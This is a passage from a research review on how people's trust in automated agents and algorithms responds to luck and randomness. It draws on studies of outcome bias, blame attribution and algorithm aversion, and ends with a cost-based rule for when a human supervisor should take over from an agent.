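Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups by how well the model predicted their trust ratings and how high those ratings were. The model predicted the trust of "Bayesian decision makers" well, while the trust of "oscillators" swung widely and that of "disbelievers" stayed low throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same groups among 130 people who watched for threats with the help of a detector that was right 62 to 70 percent of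 the time.

| Type | People | Typical trust, from 0 to 1 (geometric mean) | Typical error of the model | Trials on which they followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.57 | 0.057 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.38 | 0.243 | 40% |

The label "Bayesian" means that a model with weights fitted to the person matched their ratings, and that their trust was not very low. Nobody compared those ratings with what Bayes' rule requires, so the label overstates what the method shows. With the group's average parameters, a first failure would lower trust by only about a third of a percentage point, because the starting belief has so much weight. The model fitted disbelievers almost as well, by giving a failure about 15 times the weight of a success.

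Disbelievers may have been right to report low trust. In the group whose detector was right 62 percent of the time, threats were rare, and the detector raised 36 false alarms for every 8 correct ones. Someone who took trust to mean confidence in an alarm had good reason to rate it low. But the disbelievers' caution had a drawback. They checked for themselves on 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for the Bayesian group, and scored lower on a simultaneous second task, yet they were not significantly better at detecting threats.

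Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from seven traits, including extraversion and neuroticism, and were right 70 percent of the time. Calling everyone Bayesian would have been right about as often, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group.

A third experiment shows how luck enters such models. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in, which was faster, or sending an armoured robot first, which protected the soldier. The researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it turned out better than doing the opposite. Advice to go straight in therefore counted as a failure if there was a threat inside, even when a threat had been very unlikely. Participants' trust often fell after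 failures and rose after successes, and the same three types appeared. These data can't show whether participants whose trust fell had noticed bad advice or only bad luck.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Bayes' rule gives the weight a user should put on each result. The lens model, from the psychology of judgement, provides a formula for how accurate anyone can be when the evidence is unreliable. Egon Brunswik developed the model to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. They rely on cues that are only imperfectly related to the thing itself, as a forecaster uses today's temperature to predict tomorrow's. According to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, Brunswik blamed imperfect judgement more on the unreliability of these links than on faults in the person.

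The lens model equation fits one linear formula to the true values and another to the judgements, both using the same cues. As Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, set it out, with Rₛ here for the judge's consistency, it reads

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)).

Accuracy, rₐ, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Environmental predictability, Rₑ, is how closely the best linear combination of the cues follows the truth. G measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies their own weighting. C measures any agreement between the judgements and the truth that the linear formulas miss, for instance because the judge uses a cue the researchers left out.

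If C is zero, accuracy is the product of G, Rₑ and Rₛ. Neither G nor Rₛ can exceed 1, so accuracy cannot exceed Rₑ. A judge who weights every cue perfectly and applies those weights consistently still reaches an accuracy of only 0.6 if the cues' best prediction has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities for 259 tasks from 78 papers. On average, predictability was 0.79, the judges' skill (G × Rₛ) was 0.66, and their accuracy was 0.55. In a task with a predictability of 0.40, the same skill would give an accuracy of only about 0.26, and the judges would look half as good. G and Rₛ were almost unrelated to predictability across the tasks, so people used the cues about as well in noisy settings as in predictable ones. The judges' skill corresponds to the quality of an agent's policy, and their accuracy corresponds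 to the agent's success rate.

Low accuracy alone therefore cannot show who or what is at fault. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of cancer from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. The pathologists may have misread the slides, or the slides may contain little information about survival. Conversely, *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* attributes weather forecasters' strong record partly to their task being reasonably predictable.

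The ceiling applies to any judge, human or machine. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the equation to analyse how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The ceiling also limits both the assisting agent, whose forecasts cannot be better than the available information allows, and the user judging the agent. For that user, the truth is the agent's quality and the cues are its results. With the good and poor agents from the worked example, a single result has a correlation of 0.42 with the agent's quality in the deterministic environment and 0.25 when chance spoils 30 percent of attempts. For the number of successes in ten attempts, the correlations are 0.83 and 0.63. Even a careful user whose trust rises in proportion to that number cannot exceed these correlations, and would need about 33 attempts to reach 0.83 in the random environment.

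The equation describes a judge with fixed habits, and Scholten and colleagues object that it leaves out how people learn from experience which cues to use. The ceiling can also change, because it depends on the cues as well as the environment. A user who can assess the agent's choices has better cues than one who sees only results.

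## Why do people blame the agent for bad luck?

A user who follows Bayes' rule should lose little trust in an agent when chance probably caused its failure, and none when chance certainly did. Several habits of mind can lead people to lose more trust than this. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out (outcome bias). They credit or blame an agent for results that had other causes, and they may take a run of bad luck as a sign that the agent has got worse. Researchers have tested outcome bias and misplaced blame with automated agents, but seldom when the results depended on chance. They have studied reactions to runs of bad luck almost entirely in simple learning tasks.

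### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that judging decisions by their results is often sensible. A bad result may suggest that the decision maker ignored a known risk, and the results of a series of similar decisions help to reveal the odds. To rule out these reasons, they told participants everything the decision maker had known, including the probabilities.

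In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but which kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. When the researchers later asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, though those seven had also rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

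In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people and found a bias in the same direction. But outcome bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to repeat an earlier finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems to people.

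Medical cases leave some doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty participants rated a man's choices on a scale from −30 to 30. When he chose an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200, his choice scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. When he took the certain $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An agent that sensibly takes the safe route could therefore lose credit whenever its user learns that the risky route would have worked.

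Another experiment comes closer to the decision to leave an agent in control. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card won each of them $20. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

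Students judged a classmate who used two decks, one known to be half red and one whose mix nobody knew, and always switched after the first draw. Someone using the unknown deck has a good reason to switch after a loss and to stay after a win. Among classmates who started with the unknown deck, the losers had therefore chosen better than the winners, but students still preferred the winners. However, 67 of the 111 students did not change their answers at all. The situation was also imaginary, and the decision maker was a person rather than an assisting agent.

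*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* looked for outcome bias with an automated aid. In this memory experiment by Yang, Schemanske and Searle, the 75 participants answered both before and after they received the aid's advice, and rated their trust after each of the 40 trials. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

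| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The test compares the top two rows, where the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant ended up with a wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with a right one. The researchers interpret the difference of 1.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation, as outcome bias. Most of the loss occurred even when the participant ended up right. When the aid gave correct advice, a right final answer did not raise trust significantly more than a wrong one. The researchers suggest that participants gave the aid too little credit for rescuing them from their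 own mistakes, because people like to attribute their successes to their own merits.

Chance did not decide these results, which weakens them as evidence that people blame the agent for bad luck. Participants who ended up with a wrong answer had abandoned a right one to follow the aid. The bad advice did harm only in those trials, and a participant might reasonably hold that against the aid. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, longer detours reduced trust in the simulated car more than shorter ones did. Those detours are closer to bad luck, but the evidence that their length affected trust is thin.

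### Credit and blame in the wrong place

Attribution theory is the study in psychology of how people decide what caused a result. They may attribute it to the character or ability of whoever acted, or to the circumstances. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to overestimate the role of character and ability relative to circumstances. A user who made this error on the frozen lake would blame the agent's steering for slips caused by the ice.

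Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, looked for a similar error in data from two earlier online experiments. Participants searched a series of buildings with a simulated robot, which entered each one first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. A participant who entered a dangerous building without gear always died in the simulation, but participants also had an incentive to work quickly. The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings and advice, so people who worked with the same version of the robot received the same recommendations. Their results differed only because they made different choices about when to follow them.

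Participants then rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 7. Gurney and colleagues fitted the equation

rating = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F + effect of the robot's version + error,

where C is the share of the participant's choices that were correct and F is the share of recommendations they followed. If people judged the robot only by what it did, β₁ should be zero. The estimates, with standard errors, were:

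| Trait | β₁ in the first experiment | β₁ in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.02 ± 1.26 | 4.52 ± 1.64 |
| Integrity | 1.91 ± 0.89 | −0.71 ± 1.61 |
| Ability | 0.12 ± 1.45 | 3.03 ± 1.38 |

The first experiment had 199 ratings of benevolence and integrity, and the second had 159 participants. A β₁ of 3.02 means that someone who chose correctly every time is expected to give a rating 3.02 points higher than someone who chose wrongly every time. One more correct choice was therefore associated with a benevolence rating 0.13 points higher in the first experiment, which had 24 choices, and 0.10 points higher in the second, which had 45.

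People who did badly clearly thought the robot was less benevolent, but it is uncertain whether they also thought it was less able, and ability is the trait closest to policy quality. The first experiment showed no link between participants' results and their ratings of the robot's ability, but only 78 people completed those questions, too few for a firm conclusion. In the second experiment, the coefficient for participants' results was statistically significant, but the full equation did not fit significantly better than one with only the robot's version (p = .079).

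The analysis is also correlational. β₁ compares people who followed the robot equally often, so those with more correct choices must have been better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. They may have rated the robot higher because they understood its explanations better. Gurney and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as participants' mood after the mission or a preference for blaming the robot rather than themselves. If people mainly wanted to avoid blaming themselves, the effect might disappear for passengers who only watch, since they have made no choices to feel bad about.

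People find it harder to place blame when the result comes only after many decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game six times, for up to seven minutes each time. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to keep for defence, and another recommended how many to send to attack. The final score reflected all of the player's decisions. Players scored best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less.

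After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. They switched much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misidentified the cause of their defeats and tended to blame one of the advisers.

The players' behaviour supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The researchers collected trust ratings for each adviser but did not analyse them, and a player who holds aircraft back after a defeat may simply have become cautious. They also identified the best strategy from the scores but did not prove that no other was better. The difficulty they describe would still arise on the frozen lake if the user saw only where the agent ended up. A fall on the twelfth move could come from a slip, bad steering on that square or a poor choice of route at the start.

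### Taking noise for a decline

Psychologists who study learning distinguish two reasons why a result may be surprising. Expected uncertainty is variation that a person knows about and cannot remove, while unexpected uncertainty arises when the rules may have changed. *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability* illustrates the difference with a journey to work. Traffic makes the journey longer on some days than on others, but if roadworks close the usual route, the average journey becomes longer. Similarly, a good agent on slippery ice will fail occasionally for as long as it is used, while an agent with a damaged sensor has become worse.

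The difference matters because it determines how fast a person should learn. In a standard model called the delta rule, a person revises an estimate after each result by

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

When a user estimates an agent's reliability, each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Under the delta rule, the estimate is an average of past results that gives recent ones the most weight. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* proposes learning models of this kind for automation.

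*A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* explains that the learning rate, α, should be low when results are noisy but the underlying odds are stable, because each result carries little information. α should be high when the odds have probably changed, because old results no longer apply. In the model in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, strong evidence of a sudden change pushes α towards 1.

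The good agent from the earlier worked example succeeds in 66.5 percent of attempts when chance spoils 30 percent of them. If a user has learned this figure and the agent then fails three times in a row, the user's estimate falls to 48 percent at a learning rate of α = 0.1. A user who wrongly suspects a breakdown and learns at α = 0.3 ends up at 23 percent, although the agent has not changed.

Runs like this are common in a random environment. Over 20 attempts, this agent has a 40 percent chance of failing at least three times in a row. In the deterministic environment, where it fails only 5 percent of the time, the chance is 0.2 percent. Now suppose that the user thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent has broken down and performs like the poor agent in the example. If three failures follow, that belief should rise as shown here:

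| | Deterministic environment | Chance spoils 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the agent has broken down, before the failures | 5% | 5% |
| The same belief after three failures in a row | 96% | 21% |

When a predictable machine fails three times in a row, its user is right to suspect a breakdown. A user who keeps this habit in a random environment will repeatedly suspect breakdowns that have not happened.

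Most of the evidence that people make this mistake comes from learning tasks without an automated agent. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* describes a proposal that anxious people have trouble estimating noise and so misread random fluctuations as change. In an experiment it cites, people with high anxiety were more likely than others to switch options after a loss. An anxious user might abandon an unlucky agent sooner for the same reason, but this is a guess.

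People also do not always adjust their learning rate in the direction the theory recommends. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, about 140 adolescents and adults learned faster in a stable environment than in a changing one, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. If people cannot reliably tell when to learn fast, they may overreact to noise in some settings and miss a real decline in the agent's performance in others.

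*Neural correspondence to spectrum of environmental uncertainty in multiple-cue probability judgment system* (Chang, Seong and Yi, 2025) describes an experiment with a display that resembles automation. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 19 people as they predicted on which side of a screen a light bulb would appear. Arrows from five simulated agents pointed left or right, and the majority was wrong in 0, 10 or 50 percent of trials. A brain response that peaks around 0.4 seconds after the result was largest in the 50 percent condition. The researchers take this to mean that people had stopped using the arrows and so had less to keep in mind. They did not measure trust or learning rates, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone mistook noise for a decline in the agents' performance.

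Some evidence from automation suggests otherwise. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists worked with an AI system that recognised pills. A wrong prediction changed their trust by 15.8 points on average, and a correct one by only 3.0. But each further wrong prediction changed trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. We would expect this if the pharmacists came to see errors as part of the system's normal performance rather than as signs of decline.

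### When people forgive a failure

Some failures cost an agent much less than others, and later successes can repair the damage. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay either on the robot or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers gave bets on the robot a plus sign and bets on the coin a minus sign, which produced a score for perceived reliability from −5 to 5. One failure changed this score as follows:

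| What the robot did | Average change (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 ± 0.84 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 ± 0.87 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 ± 0.82 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 ± 0.84 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 ± 0.90 |

With about 30 people per video, the evidence that these failures differ is weak (p = .034, or .068 after correction for multiple tests). The flask result is also misleading because 42 percent of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

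The robot lost the most trust when it went for the right object but failed to carry out its plan, and less when it chose the wrong object altogether. This is bad for a good agent in a random environment, because bad luck also gives sound plans poor results. But participants were betting on whether the robot would succeed rather than grading its decisions, and a robot that cannot grip a bottle is a poor bet however well it plans.

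Perceived reliability recovered quickly. When a single video showed the robot failing and then succeeding, the score rose about as much as it did after a success alone. After two more successful videos, 95 percent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Participants whose first video had ended in failure still had lower scores than the rest (3.88 versus 4.58), which is reasonable because they had seen one fewer success.

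However, no participant in this experiment saw more than one failure. Violette and colleagues doubt that perceived reliability would stay high if a robot failed repeatedly, and even the best agent fails repeatedly in a random environment. Participants also only watched videos and could not stop the robot or do the task themselves.

People also forgive an agent's errors less when the task looks easy. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 finding by Madhavan and colleagues that people distrusted an automated detector and underestimated its reliability when it failed on images that looked easy to them. Those errors also led people to disagree with the detector more often on hard images and to perform worse themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar finding by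 Papenmeier and colleagues that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

The same pattern may appear in the memory experiment by Yang's team. When wrong advice led to a wrong final answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first answer had been correct and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong. This difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

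Judging an agent less harshly for failing at a hard task is largely consistent with Bayes' rule, because good agents often fail at such tasks too, so the failure is weak evidence that the agent is poor. But people judge difficulty by what is hard for them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* suggests that poor light or a partly hidden figure might make people more forgiving of a missed detection, but notes that some difficulties an AI faces are not intuitive for humans. Randomness in the environment can be just as hard to notice, and users who do not notice it will not allow for it when they judge the agent.

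## Why do people prefer their own judgement when results are hard to predict?

Blaming an agent for bad luck is a misjudgement, but forecasting experiments show that people also turn down algorithms they have judged correctly. As outcomes become harder to predict, people more often choose their own forecasts over those of the best possible algorithm, even when they know it is better on average. The leading explanation is that they care more about being exactly right than about keeping their errors small.

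### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on a forecasting formula that outperforms human judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with 2,367 participants. The task was to forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information. Some participants first saw how well the model did, some how well a human did, some both and some neither. They then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

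People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

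*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies, with 4,820 participants, that varied how predictable outcomes were. Some outcomes followed from an equation and others were random, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. Participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible forecasting strategy. They chose their own more often as uncertainty increased, even when they recognised that the algorithm performed better on average, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked.

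This is the forecasting equivalent of putting a perfect agent on slippery ice, because the algorithm's policy stayed as good as it could be and only the environment changed. But the choice between forecasts measures reliance rather than trust, so people who chose their own forecasts may have trusted the algorithm as much as before.

### Why the first error matters most

Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this preference to diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

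A simple way to write this is to say that an error of size e feels as bad as e^α, with α between 0 and 1. If α is ½, the felt cost is the square root of the error. Take a steady forecaster who is always off by 4, and a variable one who is off by 0 or 10 with equal chance:

| | Steady forecaster | Variable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4 | 5 |
| Average squared error | 16 | 50 |
| Average square root of the error | 2 | 1.58 |

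The variable forecaster has a larger average error and a much larger average squared error, which many statistical models minimise. But it seems better to someone who feels each error in proportion to its square root, or to any power α below about 0.76.

People tend to think that algorithms forecast consistently and that their own forecasts vary. A second example shows why randomness then makes the algorithm less attractive. Suppose a formula gives a whole number, which the algorithm always predicts. A person's guess differs from that number by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal chance. In the deterministic version, the outcome is the formula's number. In the random version, the outcome is 1 higher or 1 lower than that number, depending on a coin toss.

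| | Algorithm, deterministic | Person, deterministic | Algorithm, random | Person, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Average error | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average square root of the error | 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.03 |

The coin toss reduces the algorithm's real advantage from 1.2 to 0.4, so the user gains less by choosing it but should still do so. The felt advantage falls from 0.97 to 0.03. If α were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the user's own guesses would feel slightly better than the algorithm's.

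Other results from the nine studies fit this explanation. People tended to choose the forecasting method they thought most likely to produce a near-perfect answer. All else equal, they preferred methods whose performance varied more. In one experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

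Outcome bias and misplaced blame distort what a user believes about an agent, so better information could in principle correct those beliefs. Diminishing sensitivity is a preference about how much each error matters, which Bayes' rule does not determine. A user could know exactly how much of the error is due to chance, hold the right belief about the algorithm and still reject it. Beliefs do play some part, because participants thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect than the algorithm's. That belief is correct in the second example, but it may be overconfidence elsewhere.

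Researchers have cited a 1986 article by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn for opposite claims about whether people expect algorithms to be perfect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites it for the idea that people expect algorithms to err but think humans capable of perfection. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, use it to argue that people expect perfection from algorithms and so find their errors striking. The first idea fits Dietvorst and Bharti's results better, because their participants chose their own judgement in the hope of a perfect answer.

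### What people want from a prediction

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested diminishing sensitivity more directly in 16 studies. In one, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the middle value was 4 and the most common value was 5. Predicting 3.2 would minimise the expected squared error, and predicting 4 would minimise the expected absolute error, but 68 percent of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5. In another study, people rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. Their ratings fell by 2.30 points for the first unit of error and by at most 0.95 points for each further unit.

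One study closely resembles the coin toss example. A "number machine" turned three inputs into an output by a fixed formula and then randomly added or subtracted 1. After 20 practice rounds, 501 participants chose whether their own prediction or a model's would determine their bonus. For half of the participants, the model left out the random step and was always off by one. For the other half, it included a guess at the random step, so it was exactly right half the time and off by two otherwise. Both versions had the same average error and gave the same expected bonus.

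Only 36 percent of participants chose the model that was always off by one, compared with 51 percent for the model that guessed. Choosing their own predictions over the model's cost most people money. Their practice predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model during practice.

Diminishing sensitivity explains the gap of 15 percentage points, but it does not explain why 49 percent of participants rejected the model that guessed. That model was already exactly right half the time, and nobody could expect to do better because the last step was random. These participants gave up average accuracy without improving their chance of a perfect answer. They may have overestimated themselves or wanted to make their own decisions.

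Most people also care about how large a model's errors are, not only how often it is exactly right. In a study with 504 participants, one model was always off by one. The other was exactly right in two rounds out of ten, but off by 4 or 8 in the rest. The expected bonus was the same for both, but 92 percent chose the model that was always off by one. The square-root rule predicts this choice, because the average felt error is 1 for that model and 1.93 for the other. Only someone with α below about 0.13 would prefer the other model.

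Small financial incentives did not remove people's preference for exactly right predictions. In a study with 502 participants, the bonus fell with the square of the error, but 87 percent still chose a model that had been exactly right in six of nine rounds over one that had never been right but earned more. Their choice cost them about 6 cents on an expected bonus of $1.07.

Not all the evidence fits. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative survey of how many errors people would accept from automated decisions. It found no sign of diminishing sensitivity and no link with people's attitude to risk. However, the survey concerned the number of wrong decisions, whereas Dietvorst studied the size of forecast errors.

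The evidence on demanding goals is also mixed. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm was better. But in one of the 2015 experiments, with 206 participants, people paid for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people paid for getting within 5 (p = .059). The opposite would be expected if people reject algorithms for missing demanding targets. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people's greater confidence in their own forecasts when the target was easy.

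### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

Workers may also override an algorithm because following it could make them look dispensable. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who predicts which of two outcomes will occur. A high-skill worker is more accurate than the algorithm and a low-skill worker is less accurate, but only the worker knows which type they are. The worker wants to appear high-skill to a manager, who sees both forecasts and the outcome.

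Forecasts would be most accurate if low-skill workers always followed the algorithm and high-skill workers always used their own information. But then a single override would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so low-skill workers would want to override the algorithm too. Weitzner shows that low-skill workers must therefore override it some of the time, even though they know it is more accurate than they are.

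In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55 percent of the time, the algorithm 60 percent and high-skill workers 62 percent. Low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only 1.5 percent of disagreements. On average, the workers' forecasts are right 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm alone and 61 percent if each worker used the algorithm efficiently.

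Weitzner also proves that workers override the algorithm more often as it becomes less accurate, because an override is then less likely to be a mistake. High-skill workers also disagree with a less accurate algorithm more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. Solving Weitzner's equation for low-skill workers who are right 55 percent of the time and high-skill workers who are right 90 percent of the time shows that low-skill workers override the algorithm in 46 percent of disagreements if it is right 80 percent of the time, and in 88 percent if it is right 60 percent of the time.

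This resembles Dietvorst and Bharti's finding, but the proof assumes that only the algorithm gets worse, whereas a random environment also makes the workers' forecasts less accurate. If chance reversed one outcome in five after everyone had forecast, low-skill workers in the same example would override the 80 percent algorithm in about 50 percent of disagreements, up from 46 percent. Concern for reputation may therefore be a better explanation of why people override algorithms in general than of why they do so more when outcomes are random.

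Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that workers followed AI recommendations less often when an evaluator could see how often they did so. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide who received a better-paid second job. Workers changed their answer to match the AI in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, but in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could also see how often they made such changes. Their accuracy was also lower in the second case, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent.

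Workers held back from adopting the AI's recommendations even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, they penalised adopting three recommendations slightly more than giving one wrong answer.

Almog did not vary how predictable the task was, and the participants in Dietvorst's online studies had no manager evaluating them. The two explanations therefore rest on different evidence, but both could apply to an operator whose manager reviews every takeover.

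### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, the opposite of algorithm aversion. The effect weakened among experts and when people compared the algorithm's estimate with their own. Someone supervising an agent compares its judgement with their own, so the effect may do little to protect their trust in the agent.

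*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example. Sales are hard to predict, so uncertainty alone does not always make people avoid AI.

Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers argue that this aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how it is studied. An average over many tasks cannot show what happens when one task becomes more random, which Dietvorst and Bharti tested.

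### From one forecast to a whole task

Most of these experiments asked people to choose a forecaster once. Supervising an agent involves many steps, and Dietvorst acknowledges that people may weigh errors differently over many predictions. This could change whether they prefer the steady or the variable forecaster. Suppose that a user's displeasure is the square root of the total error. For two forecasts, the user would still prefer the variable forecaster (2.70 against 2.83), but for three they would prefer the steady one (3.46 against 3.55). A user who judges every step separately would continue to prefer the variable forecaster.

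Leffrang and colleagues had 87 people forecast the water level of a river over ten rounds, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and the other nine were good. After the error, people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice grew more over time than their use of the expert's. But a single early error is easier to attribute to a one-off fault than the repeated errors that a random environment produces.

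Diminishing sensitivity also requires errors of different sizes. On the frozen lake, the agent either reaches the goal or fails, so any rule that penalises failure favours the agent that succeeds more often, however strongly the user wants perfection. The preference for variable performance could matter more for tasks with degrees of failure, such as the detours in Luo and colleagues' simulated car. Even there, it might reverse if large errors were dangerous. Dietvorst notes that people generally avoid risk when money is at stake, and a crash is more serious than losing a few cents of bonus.

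Participants in most of these experiments also had to accept the algorithm's forecasts completely or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A user who can take over from an agent at any step already has some control, so they might keep using a good agent in a random environment even if they would reject it when making a single, final choice.

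## When do people step in and take over?

Someone who supervises an agent can take over at any point, so at every move they choose between its judgement and their own. A random environment gives them more bad results to react to, but a bad result is not always a good reason to take over.

### A rule for taking over

Let V_self be the expected value of doing the task oneself, V_agent the expected value of leaving it to the agent, and c the cost of switching, such as effort or lost time. A user should take over when

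V_self − c > V_agent.

Suppose that without bad luck the agent would succeed in 95 percent of attempts and the user in 80 percent. If bad luck spoils 30 percent of attempts no matter who is in control, the agent succeeds in 66.5 percent and the user in 56 percent. The agent still does better, so the user should leave it in control. More bad luck would not change this as long as it spoils the same share of each one's attempts.

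Shared noise also narrows the gap between the user's and the agent's success rates, here from 15 percentage points to 10.5. Now suppose that without noise the user would succeed 95 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent, and that taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than 12 points. The user should then take over without noise but not with it. If users judge both success rates correctly, shared noise should therefore leave the intervention rate unchanged or lower it.

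Randomness justifies a takeover if it harms the agent's performance more than the user's, or if taking over avoids the risk altogether. For example, an operator may land a drone before a storm even if they think the drone flies perfectly well.

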